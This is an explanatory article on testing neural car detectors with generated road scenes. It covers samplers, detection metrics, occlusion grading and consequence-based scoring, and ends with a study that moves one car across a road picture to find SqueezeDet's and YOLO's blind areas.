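# Testing car detectors on synthetic scenes: rare poses, occlusion and overlap

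## How a car detector is tested on generated scenes

A car detector is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a camera image of a road and returns a rectangle around each car in it. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors to locate the vehicles around them. Engineers usually test a detector on photographs taken from a moving car, on which people have drawn the correct rectangles. These photographs are expensive to collect and label, and few of them show the situations testers most want to try, such as collisions. Over the past decade, researchers have therefore also tested detectors on scenes generated by a game engine, a 3D renderer or a driving simulator. The software records the exact position of every car, and the tester can move one car or change the time of day without changing anything else.

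Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* that it had become practically impossible to prove that a network always detects a particular object, and they proposed searching systematically for its mistakes instead. This is usually called falsification. The tester states a requirement, such as that the detector must draw a box around every car within 50 metres, and looks for inputs that break it, which are called counterexamples.

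### What the detector returns

Several of the founding experiments tested SqueezeDet, a small network (7.9 megabytes) that is also fast (57 images a second on a graphics card of the time). Wu, Wan and colleagues (*SqueezeDet*, 2016) designed it for driving, then trained and tested it on KITTI, a benchmark of road photographs with labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The network is old now, but detectors still return boxes, each with a class and a score.

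SqueezeDet first reduces the picture to a coarse grid. Each grid centre has nine anchors, which are reference boxes of preset shapes. For each anchor, the last layer computes eight numbers: four that shift and stretch the anchor into a predicted box, one confidence score, and three probabilities for the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian. An anchor centred at x̂ with width ŵ gives a predicted box centred at x̂ + ŵ·δx with width ŵ·exp(δw), where δx and δw are two of the network's outputs. The vertical position and height are computed the same way. A KITTI picture of 1242 by 375 pixels yields 15,048 boxes.

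The confidence score stands for a product:

confidence = Pr(object) × IoU(predicted box, true box)

Pr(object) is the probability that the box contains an object. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. For example, a predicted box might be the same size as the true box, 100 pixels wide and 50 high, but sit 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 50 = 3,750 pixels and together cover 125 × 50 = 6,250, which gives an IoU of 0.6. The predicted box would pass a test that requires an IoU above 0.5 but fail one that requires an IoU above 0.7.

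On the road there is no true box to compare with, so the confidence score is only an estimate, and a misplaced box can get a high score. Training pushes the score of the anchor that best fits a real object towards the IoU its box actually reached, and the scores of all other anchors towards zero. To label a box, SqueezeDet multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability. The conference version of the paper, by Wu, Iandola and colleagues, gives the example of a box with a confidence of 0.75 and probabilities of 0.8 for car, 0.1 for bike and 0.1 for person. SqueezeDet labels that box a car, with a final score of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

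Most of the 15,048 boxes are useless, and many of the good ones describe the same car. SqueezeDet keeps the 64 boxes with the highest scores and passes them to non-maximum suppression. This step takes the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best box left. It removes duplicates well, but when one car stands partly in front of another, it can also delete the correct box for the second car because that box overlaps the first one too much.

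Two numbers then describe how well the surviving boxes match the real cars. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that have a correct box:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts correct boxes, FP (false positives) counts boxes that match no real car, and FN (false negatives) counts real cars without a box. If a street holds four cars and the detector returns five boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. On KITTI, Wu and colleagues found a recall of 91% over all classes when they kept every box SqueezeDet produced, and somewhat above 80% when they kept the top 64. So keeping only the top 64 loses some objects before non-maximum suppression deletes any boxes.

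The paper also shows examples of the network's mistakes. In one picture, the network puts a box on the reflection of a car in a window. In another, it labels a cyclist as a pedestrian. A third box is on the right object but is too loose to pass an IoU threshold of 0.7. In the last picture, the network misses a car that is cut off by the image border and overlapped by other cars.

### The test loop

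To test a detector on generated scenes, the tester first chooses what to vary. An image of KITTI size consists of about 1.4 million numbers, and almost every combination of them is noise, so the tester varies semantic features, which are properties of the scene that a person can name, and gives each one a range. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) lists the position and orientation of a car, its model and colour, the time of day and the weather, and defines a scene as a configuration of objects in three-dimensional space. The simplest example from Dreossi and colleagues has three features, each running from 0 to 1: how far to the right the car stands, how far away it is, and how much contrast the picture has. Each point in this cube corresponds to one picture, so (0, 0, 0) is a car on the left, close to the camera, at high contrast, and (1, 1, 1) is a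 distant car on the right at low contrast.

Next the tester draws a scene from these ranges. With one car on one road, any point in them works. But Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, point out that twelve cars placed uniformly at random would face sideways or backwards and even intersect each other. They designed a small programming language, also called Scenic, in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes, with conditions such as "on the road" and "roughly along the direction of traffic". The software discards draws that break a condition and tries again, which took a few seconds per scene in their experiments.

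The renderer turns the scene into an image, the detector runs on that image, and a scoring program compares the detector's boxes with the ground truth, meaning the correct boxes. The great advantage of a generated scene is that nobody has to draw the correct boxes. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains that the generator itself placed the car, so the car's location and size determine its box. However, a simulator also holds the positions of cars hidden behind buildings, and a detector that returns no box for an invisible car has made no mistake. Somebody has to remove such cars from the ground truth. The generator in the 2018 paper checked that each car it rendered was visible.

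The program then stores the features, the image and the prediction together and picks another scene. It stops when it has found a failure, used up its budget of images, or covered the ranges densely enough. The tester can collect the failures in a table, with one row per counterexample and one column per feature, and look for what they have in common, such as the same car model or the same stretch of road.

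How the loop picks the next scene strongly affects what the results mean. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of testing, distinguishes passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, from active ones, which use them. Uniform random sampling is passive. So is the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random sampling does. In one dimension it can run 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, with each new point landing in a gap. Discrepancy measures how uneven the points are. It is the largest difference, across all boxes inside the space, between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume. Low discrepancy means that no sizeable region goes untested, which helps when the failures are confined to one small region.

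An active sampler spends its images where failure looks likely. In the version that Dreossi and colleagues proposed in 2017, a statistical model (a Gaussian process) predicts the detector's score at scenes that nobody has rendered yet, together with an uncertainty for each prediction. The next scene u is the one that minimises

μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and β a constant that the tester sets. A low μ marks a scene close to known failures and a high σ marks unexplored territory, so a larger β sends the search further afield. This can turn up oddities that few people would think to try. In one driving simulation, the active search of Dreossi and colleagues varied the positions of the objects and the colour of a broken-down car, and it found that a network derived from SqueezeDet missed traffic cones when the car behind them was orange.

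The drawback of an active search is that the failures it finds tend to resemble each other, and their number depends on how intensively it is run. If 300 of 1,000 scenes from a fixed distribution fail, 30% is an estimate of the failure rate under that distribution, but the same result from an active search does not estimate the failure rate under any particular distribution.

### Where the pictures come from

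The easiest method is to paste a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road. The software shrinks the car and moves it towards the vanishing point as its distance grows, so that the perspective looks right. The 2018 generator of Dreossi and colleagues had 35 road backgrounds and 36 car pictures, placed up to three cars, and could adjust brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour over the whole image. The real background is a strength, but the car is a flat cut-out from the front or the rear, so the tester cannot turn it by 20 degrees. Darkening the image also does not switch on the car's headlights.

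A bare 3D renderer gives the tester full control of the object but supplies almost none of the road scene around it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 3D models of 30 objects, including school buses and fire trucks, and set three position coordinates and three rotation angles for each, as well as the light. The main experiments used a plain background. Such a renderer can show a bus upside down in mid-air, so the tester alone has to judge whether a scene could occur.

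Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game from 2013, contains a whole city rendered with detailed lighting. The game has no official way to control its scenes, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin that calls its internal functions. With it, they could set the position, heading and colour of each car, choose among 13 car models and 14 types of weather, and set the time of day and the camera. They did not change the shapes of the game's cars.

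CARLA is an open-source driving simulator for research. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) criticised commercial games for allowing little customisation, limited scripting and a very restricted choice of sensors. CARLA lets the user place cameras anywhere, set traffic density and read out the exact location and bounding box of every moving object. The first release had only 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of light and weather, but control has since become finer. *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes adjustable sun position, cloud cover, rain and puddles. It calls this control the main difference from Grand Theft Auto V, though the plugin of Fremont and colleagues had already narrowed it. In the pedestrian tests of *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the intensity of fog, cloud or rain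 ranges from 0 to 100%.

Even in generated scenes, the ground-truth boxes need work. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* takes its boxes from images in which CARLA labels every pixel by object type, rather than from the simulator's built-in box tool. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) presents a filter for CARLA's boxes and reports accuracy above 90% for two more recent detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, on data collected with it. This result supports the quality of the boxes, but the test did not search for scenes on which those detectors fail.

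### Real and synthetic images, in training and in testing

A car detector can be trained on photographs or generated images and tested on either. The meaning of a failure depends on which kind of image was used for training and which for testing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Example | Where a failure can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | SqueezeDet on KITTI, by Wu and colleagues | A hard scene, a gap in the training photographs, or a wrong human label |
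| Synthetic | Real | A detector trained on Grand Theft Auto V images, by Johnson-Roberson (2016) | All of these, or a difference between game images and photographs |
| Real | Synthetic | Photograph-trained networks on 3D renders, by Alcorn and colleagues | The content of the scene, or merely the look of rendered images |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | SqueezeDet trained and tested on Scenic scenes, by Fremont and colleagues | A hard scene, or a gap in the generated training set |

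Testing a photograph-trained network on renders comes closest to what a manufacturer would want to do, and it is also the hardest to interpret. Suppose the network misses a rendered car at an odd angle. The angle may be to blame, or the network may cope badly with rendered cars in general. The remedy is a control. Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each object from 36 ordinary viewpoints and gave the images to Inception-v3, a network that names the main object in a picture without drawing boxes. It was right on 83.23% of the renders, against 77.45% of real photographs from ImageNet, the collection it had learned from. So rendering as such did little harm, and a failure on the same object in a strange pose is probably about the pose. (They had used this same evaluation to pick their 30 models from about 100, so the figure flatters the renders somewhat.)

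When the training and test images are both synthetic, they no longer differ in look. Dreossi and colleagues chose this arrangement in 2018 so that all their data came from one distribution and they could compare ways of training fairly. However, a network trained this way has not been trained on photographs. A detector trained on real roads may not share the gaps in its training set, or may have others. To find out whether a particular failure recurs on real images, testers have to check recorded driving data or stage the scene in front of a camera.

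### From a scenario to the road

Say a detector fails on 40% of the images from some scenario. That sounds terrible, but how bad it is for a car on the road depends on a second number:

road failure rate = Σ P(scene type) × P(failure given scene type)

The sum runs over types of scene that do not overlap and that together cover everything the car meets. Testing on generated scenes estimates the second factor but not the first, because the tester decides how often each scene appears. Fremont and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that a condition rare in the real world can be generated as often as desired, but this also means that a condition's frequency in the test does not indicate its frequency on the road.

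Some invented numbers make the point. Let the detector fail on 40% of images in the hard scenario and on 0.5% of all others.

| Share of road images in the hard scenario (invented) | Contribution of the hard scenario | Contribution of everything else | Road failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.500% | 0.504% |
| 1 in 20 | 2.000% | 0.475% | 2.475% |

The test result is the same 40% in both rows. Yet in one world the hard scenario causes fewer than one in a hundred of the detector's failures, and in the other it causes about four in five. (A rare failure may still deserve attention, of course, if it is the kind that kills someone. The formula counts failures and does not weigh them.)

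The real experiments contain more extreme cases. Alcorn and colleagues drew all three rotation angles uniformly from the full circle, which gives a mix of poses not found in traffic on any road. For the median object, Inception-v3 gave the right label in 3.09% of poses.

The second factor also needs care because a "scene type" covers a mixture of scenes. If the scenario is "one car partly hides another", the failure rate depends on how often the generator hides 20% of the car and how often it hides 80%. A tester can correct for this by weighting each generated scene by p/q, where p is its probability on the road and q is its probability in the generator. The average of the weighted failures then estimates the failure rate on the road, provided that the generator can produce every scene that occurs there. In practice, p is hard to measure because testers have to estimate it from driving records,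 feature by feature, and the records contain few examples of rare arrangements. The weighting also doesn't correct for cases where the detector misses a car in the rendered image but would have found it in a photograph of the same scene.

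## What counts as a detection failure

A detector's failure rate depends on which outputs count as failures, and researchers have used quite different rules to decide this. If a detector finds three of the four cars in a picture, one published rule counts the picture as a success. A rule that required finding every car within 50 metres would count it as a failure if the missed car was that close.

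### Kinds of error

A detector can miss a car, put a box in the wrong place, draw several boxes on one car, draw a box on nothing, or give a box the wrong class. In the counts behind precision and recall, a missed car adds one false negative, and a duplicate box or a box on nothing adds one false positive. A badly placed box adds one of each, because the box matches no car and the car has no matching box. Any rule that simply adds up these counts therefore penalizes a box just short of the IoU threshold more than no box at all.

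*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorts false positives into four types. A localization error is a box that overlaps the right kind of object with an IoU of at least 0.1 but below 0.5, or a duplicate detection. The others are confusion with a similar object (a bus taken for a car), confusion with a dissimilar object, and confusion with the background. The paper applies this scheme to two detectors of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of roughly 10,000 photographs from Flickr. The two had similar average precision for cars, 0.56 and 0.51 (average precision summarizes precision across all levels of recall, and 1 is perfect), but they made different mistakes. Localization errors made up 53% of the first detector's most confident false positives but only 24% of the second's, while confusion with the background made up 20% and 33%, respectively.

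The scheme has some awkward corners. It files duplicates under localization, and it treats a box that is both misplaced and misclassified as a class confusion. It also leaves missed objects to a separate analysis. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, replaced it with six types that cover false positives and misses together:

| Error type | Definition, with the default thresholds |
|---|---|
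| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Localization | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |
| Classification and localization | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that a higher-scoring box has already claimed |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
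| Missed | An object without a correct box, unless a classification or localization error already accounts for it |

This scheme therefore counts a car with a loose box around it as a localization error, not a miss, whereas a plain count of false negatives includes it. Two reports on the same detector can give different numbers of "missed cars" for this reason alone.

Bolya and colleagues also argued that counting the errors of each type is not enough, because a phantom box with very low confidence does little harm to the overall score. They measure a type's importance by correcting all errors of that type and recording how much average precision rises. They start from the detector's original output each time, because the order of corrections would otherwise affect the measured gains. Suppose a detector returns 50 correct boxes, 25 duplicates and 25 phantoms. Its precision is 0.50. Removing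 the phantoms raises it to 50/75, or 0.67, and removing the duplicates next raises it to 1. Removing the duplicates appears to help twice as much, but only because they were removed last. Bolya and colleagues found this bias in the analysis tool for COCO, a large photograph collection, where it inflated the importance of background errors.

Both schemes remain in use. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends the older one for studying how an object's size and shape affect detection, and TIDE for studying the types of error. Neither identifies which part of the network caused an error. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), most errors that TIDE labels as localization errors come from the part of the detector that classifies objects.

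### One verdict for each image

A tester who wants to know what failing scenes have in common needs a verdict on each scene. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, which looked for features shared by the scenes where SqueezeDet failed, based this verdict on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

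A box matches a car if their IoU exceeds 0.5, and any further box on the same car is a false positive. The image is "correct" if its F1 score exceeds 0.8. Here is the rule applied to some small scenes:

| Scene | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, one missed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Incorrect |
| One car, three well-fitting boxes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | Incorrect |
| Three cars, one missed | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | Incorrect |
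| Four cars, one missed | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | Correct |
| Four cars, one with a box that is too loose | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Incorrect |
| Four cars found, plus a box on nothing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | Correct |

At the threshold of 0.8, an image passes only if TP > 2 × (FP + FN), which means more than two correct boxes for every error. In scenes with up to three cars, a single miss fails the image. The detector can miss one car and still pass if the scene has at least four, and two if it has at least seven.

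This rule has some odd results. The lone car with three boxes fails, although a driving system would still have the car's location. The street with four cars passes even if the missed car is the one directly ahead. A detector that draws a loose box around the fourth car fails, while one that misses the car entirely passes. The rule works best when every scene has the same small number of cars. If the number varies, a search for the causes of failure may partly measure its effect. An empty road with no boxes gives 0/0, so the tester has to decide separately how to score it.

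Pooling avoids the problem of unequal scenes. The tester adds up TP, FP and FN over the whole test set and computes precision and recall once, so each car counts equally. However, pooling hides how the misses are distributed. Suppose two detectors are tested on ten pictures with four cars each, and neither draws a surplus box. Detector A misses one car in every picture. Detector B misses all four cars in two pictures, two cars in a third, and none elsewhere. Each misses 10 of 40 cars, so both have a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. Under the F1 rule, A passes all ten pictures and B passes seven. The pooled figures don't reveal B's three failures, which a tester would want to know about when looking for the conditions that make a detector miss cars.

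Pooled figures also depend on the confidence a box needs before it counts. A lower threshold lets in more correct boxes and more incorrect ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision removes this choice by sorting all boxes by confidence, calculating precision and recall at each point down the list, and taking the area under the resulting curve. But a detector in a car on the road has to run at a particular threshold, and two detectors with the same average precision can perform differently at that threshold.

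Yes-or-no matching treats a box with an IoU of 0.49 the same as no box at all, since both leave the car unmatched. Continuous scores, such as the IoU or the detector's confidence, preserve the difference. They are especially useful in an active search, which needs a number that worsens gradually as a scene gets harder. However, confidence can be high for a phantom, and IoU is much stricter on small boxes. Shifting a box sideways by 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.90 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but 0.60 if it is 20 pixels wide. Averages can also hide a missed car, since a mean IoU of 0.75 over four cars might come from four slightly loose boxes or from three perfect boxes and a miss.

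### Cars that other cars hide

The correct boxes are harder to define when one car is in front of another. Detectors also struggle with these scenes. Fremont and colleagues found that partly overlapping cars were hard for a detector trained on ordinary game traffic.

The first choice is whether the correct box should surround the whole car or just the part the camera can see. Suppose a car would fill a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, but a truck hides its left 60 pixels. A perfect box around the visible part is 40 pixels wide. If the ground truth covers the whole car, one box lies inside the other, so the IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, which is 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, that counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The same happens if the detector boxes the whole car and the ground truth covers only the visible part. In general, a box that is perfect under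 one convention fails under the other when more than 50% of the full box is hidden at a threshold of 0.5, or more than 30% at a threshold of 0.7.

Whole-car boxes help a planner, which must account for how much road the other car takes up, but they require the detector to estimate where the hidden part ends. Visible-part boxes can be checked against the pixels, but they make a half-hidden car look like a narrow one. Either convention can work as long as the training and test labels use the same one.

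The next decision is how much of a car must be visible before a miss counts. The KITTI benchmark grades its labels for this purpose. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes labels that record each object's three-dimensional box and its levels of occlusion (something stands in front of it) and truncation (the image border cuts it off). In TensorFlow's listing for its copy of the data, the occlusion codes are 0 for fully visible, 1 for partly occluded, 2 for largely occluded and 3 for unknown. These are coarse human judgements. The cvlibs change log for KITTI mentions occlusion labels and box corrections from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

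The benchmark's rules, on cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), turn the grades into three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Minimum box height | Most occlusion allowed | Most truncation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

For cars the required overlap is 70%, stricter than the 50% in the F1 rule. Detected boxes below the minimum height do not count as false positives, and neither do boxes in "don't care" areas, which contain unlabelled objects. Until April 2017 the scoring program applied the minimum height only to the true boxes, so a correct detection of a car 30 pixels tall counted as a false positive at the easy level.

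Even with these limits, people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes at the hard level, which caps recall at 98%. That matters now that scores are so high. ViKIENet, a method from 2025 at the top of the cvlibs list, reaches an average precision of 98.06% at the moderate level and 93.21% at the hard level. (Several methods on the list also use laser scans, so it is not purely a ranking of camera detectors.)

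Benchmarks like this can also make occlusion look unimportant. Hoiem and colleagues graded occlusion at four levels for seven kinds of object, including aeroplanes. One detector's precision, adjusted for the number of objects in each group, fell from 0.49 on unobstructed aeroplanes to 0.23, 0.08 and 0.00 as more of the aeroplane was hidden. But they estimated that making a detector completely robust to occlusion would raise average precision by only a few percentage points, because few objects in the photographs were heavily hidden. The grading rule matters far more in a generated test with many hidden cars.

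Labels from a game engine or simulator may be unsuitable for judging an image. For example, a projected three-dimensional box covers the whole car, including any part hidden behind a wall. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, found several such problems when generating crowded street scenes. The simulator placed some pedestrians entirely behind other objects, while others showed only as tiny clusters of pixels. An earlier method had estimated a pedestrian's distance from the pixels inside that person's box, but in a crowd the box also contains other people, including four in the background in one example. For several pedestrians the error exceeded 20 metres, even with perfectly fitted boxes, which would make any score that depends on distance unreliable.

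Lyssenko and colleagues solved this by working out which person each pixel belongs to. Their software takes a pixel's depth from the simulator, traces the pixel back to a point in the three-dimensional street, and checks which person's 3D box contains that point. The method assumes that the boxes do not intersect. They built it for pedestrians but note that it extends easily to vehicles. A tester can use it to count each car's visible pixels, then render the car again with nothing in front of it and divide the first count by the new one to get the visible share. The tester still has to choose how much of a car must be visible for it to count in the ground truth. If a generator places 100 cars, ten of them completely hidden, and the detector finds 81, its recall is 81% with every car in the ground truth and 90% with the hidden ones removed.

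### Scoring by consequence

All these rules count cars equally once they pass the visibility limits, although some clearly matter more for driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount.

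The simplest remedy is to count only cars within a certain distance, or only those in the lane ahead. This is cheap and easy to understand, but a hard limit of 50 metres ignores the car at 51 metres, whatever its speed. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the test vehicle would have to brake. If it approaches an object at a closing speed Δv, from a distance R and with a reaction time t, and the object keeps a constant speed, the braking needed is

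a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 30 metres ahead requires braking at 1.9 m/s². At 15 metres it requires 4.2 m/s², just above the 4 m/s² at which they call a miss critical. Their full calculation for missed cars also allows for the other car's acceleration. A missed car's score is the highest braking required while the detector was missing it. A phantom box's score is the average braking required multiplied by the time the box persisted, because a brief phantom may cause only momentary braking, while a lasting one can slow the car considerably. In one recording, a phantom persisted for 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s², but its total came to 7.2 metres per second, or about 26 km/h.

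They applied this to three detection systems. All three used laser scans, and one also used cameras. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The scores also changed the ranking. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantom cars accounted for a third less unnecessary braking in total. On a second collection, Argoverse 2, the order was reversed.

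The physical units make these scores look more exact than they are. The largest phantom score for a car was 200 metres per second, which is faster than any car would be driving. A more serious problem is that the method ignores lanes when it selects objects that could conceivably collide with the vehicle within five seconds. About 90% of the missed nuScenes cars that it rated critical were off the vehicle's path, at a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. The results also still depend on the matching rule. Its limit is 2 metres, so a box whose centre is 2.1 metres off counts as a miss. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, and explicitly not to certify safety.

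Persistence can also go into the requirement itself. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a certain time. A simple requirement might be

always (car visible within 30 m → within 0.5 s, a box matches it)

With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a detector that misses the car in every other picture meets this requirement with a recall of 50%, while one that finds the car in 90% of the pictures violates it by missing the car for one whole second. The second detector may well be worse for a planner that stores the recent positions of cars.

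*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic of this kind that also covers positions and regions in space. Some of its checks need no ground truth. For instance, a tester could flag a box that vanishes from the middle of the road for a single frame and then returns, without knowing where the cars really were. Software can check recordings against part of the logic in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Fremont and colleagues apply temporal logic to the whole driving system, with tools that search for simulations in which the system breaks a requirement. A drawback of temporal logic is that somebody has to choose and defend the 30 metres and the half second. It also needs sequences of images, so it doesn't work on separate still scenes.

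Another approach asks what an error does to the planned route. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, fed correct object positions to a planning program, then shifted the objects by 0.6 metres and let the program drive in simulation. They compared the usual mean average precision (mAP) with a planning-aware version that rejects a box if its nearest surface lies more than 0.5 metres too far away:

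| Shift | mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, moved nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, moved farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, moved farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

This is good evidence that the direction of an error matters. The car stops early when close objects seem nearer than they are and drives worse when they seem farther away. Ordinary mAP hardly distinguishes these two errors. But the new score falls too far in the last row, to 25.0, although the driving barely changes. Much of this drop is due to the size of the shift, since 0.6 metres is just over the 0.5-metre limit. The score also leaves out occluded objects, on the grounds that they often have little effect on planning. That would exclude the half-hidden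 cars that many generated tests are about, including one about to pull out.

The most direct test is to connect the detector to a planner and count how many drives succeed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) does this with two planners, and counts a drive as successful if the car causes no collision, stays on the road, breaks no rules and doesn't stall. When the planners received the correct objects instead of a detector's boxes, one succeeded in 89.7% of the drives and the other in 56.8%. With the weaker planner, many drives would therefore fail for reasons other than the detector.

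*MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing the separate parts of a driving system, counts only the errors made within a set time before the system fails. This excludes errors made long before a crash, but it also makes the count depend on luck. If the detector loses a car for two seconds and the drive ends safely, the error isn't counted, even though it could have caused a collision in heavier traffic.

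## One car moved across a road picture: where SqueezeDet and YOLO lost it

In one of the earliest experiments of this kind, Dreossi and colleagues (2017) pasted a Honda Civic onto a single picture of a country road in 1,000 different places. They ran two detectors on each resulting picture: SqueezeDet and YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast detector for many kinds of object. Each detector did badly in a different area of the road.

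Each picture has only one car, so no other car can hide it or take its box. A low score therefore has fewer possible causes than in a crowded scene, but this study's results are still not enough to tell them all apart.

### How the car moves and shrinks

Each picture is the size of a KITTI photograph, and its settings, such as the car's position and the contrast, range from 0 to 1. The car can move sideways between the edges of the road, and in depth from close to the camera to the vanishing point, where the edges of a straight road seem to meet.

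The car's size has to match its distance. Suppose the camera is at height H above a flat road and has a focal length of f pixels. For a car of width W at distance Z,

width in the picture = f × W / Z

drop of the wheels below the horizon = f × H / Z

The width is therefore always W/H times the drop. If the wheels move halfway up to the horizon, the car is twice as far away and must shrink to half its width. The 2017 generator does this by shrinking the car towards the vanishing point. Dreossi and colleagues built the 2018 generator for retraining experiments. In it, a person draws a trapezoid on each background to mark where cars may stand and sets the car's scale at the near and far edges. The software interpolates the scale in between.

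The same step up the picture covers more road when the car is farther away. If the distance setting y moves the car evenly up the picture, its distance in metres is Z₀ / (1 − y), where Z₀ is the closest position. With Z₀ at 8 metres, a setting of 0.5 means 16 metres and 0.9 means 80 metres. Half the pictures would show a car within 16 metres, and only a tenth would show one beyond 80. A tiny blind area near the vanishing point may therefore cover a hundred metres of road, compared with only a few metres for a large one at the bottom of the picture.

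### Choosing the 1,000 places

Dreossi and colleagues chose the car's positions with the Halton sequence. To get the sideways position for a picture, the tester writes the picture's number in base 2, reverses the digits and puts "0." in front. The distance comes from the same procedure in base 3. For example, picture 6 is 110 in base 2, which becomes 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. In base 3 it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9.

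| Picture | Base 2 | Sideways position | Base 3 | Distance setting | Area of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | Right, middle distance |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 | Left, far |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 | Right, near |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 | Left, middle distance |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 | Right, far |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 | Left, near |

The last column divides the road into two halves and three distance bands, with exactly one picture for each of the six areas. Odd-numbered pictures go to the right half and even-numbered ones to the left, and the remainder after dividing the picture's number by 3 sets the band, so any six consecutive numbers cover all six areas. Six random draws would leave two areas empty on average and fill all six only 1.5% of the time.

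The same argument works on finer grids if the number of columns is a power of 2 and the number of rows is a power of 3. On a 32 by 27 grid, the first 864 Halton points put one picture in each cell. The same number of random draws would leave about 318 cells empty, and a small blind spot could easily lie in one of them.

*Paracosm* (2019), which presents a language and tool for testing driving systems, compares random and Halton sampling in a simulated pedestrian crossing. Halton sampling spread the tests more evenly and revealed more failures, especially when there were few tests. This makes sense because random sampling leaves larger gaps when there are fewer points.

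The advantage shrinks as the number of features grows, because each feature needs its own prime number as a base. The 2018 generator has 14 features, so a plain Halton sequence would use the thirteenth and fourteenth primes, 41 and 43, for the last two. Their first 40 points would be (1/41, 1/43), (2/41, 2/43) and so on, all on one straight line, so the two features would rise together through the first 40 pictures. Testers can avoid this by scrambling the digits or skipping points.

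### What the maps showed

For every picture, Dreossi and colleagues plotted the position of the car's centre, the detector's confidence and the IoU of its box. They also laid the results over the road picture to show where each network had trouble. SqueezeDet's confidence and IoU were generally high, but it had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's confidence and IoU fell as the car moved away, and it had a blind area at the far left.

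The paper presents these results as coloured maps with a short description. It doesn't give the number of pictures in either blind area, or the confidence and IoU below which a detection counted as a failure. So the maps show where the detectors had trouble, but not how often they missed the car or which missed it more.

YOLO's decline with distance is easier to explain than the blind areas at the sides. A distant car covers fewer pixels, so the network has less detail to use. Some of the fall in IoU would occur even if the detector placed its boxes equally well at every distance, because an error of a few pixels lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one.

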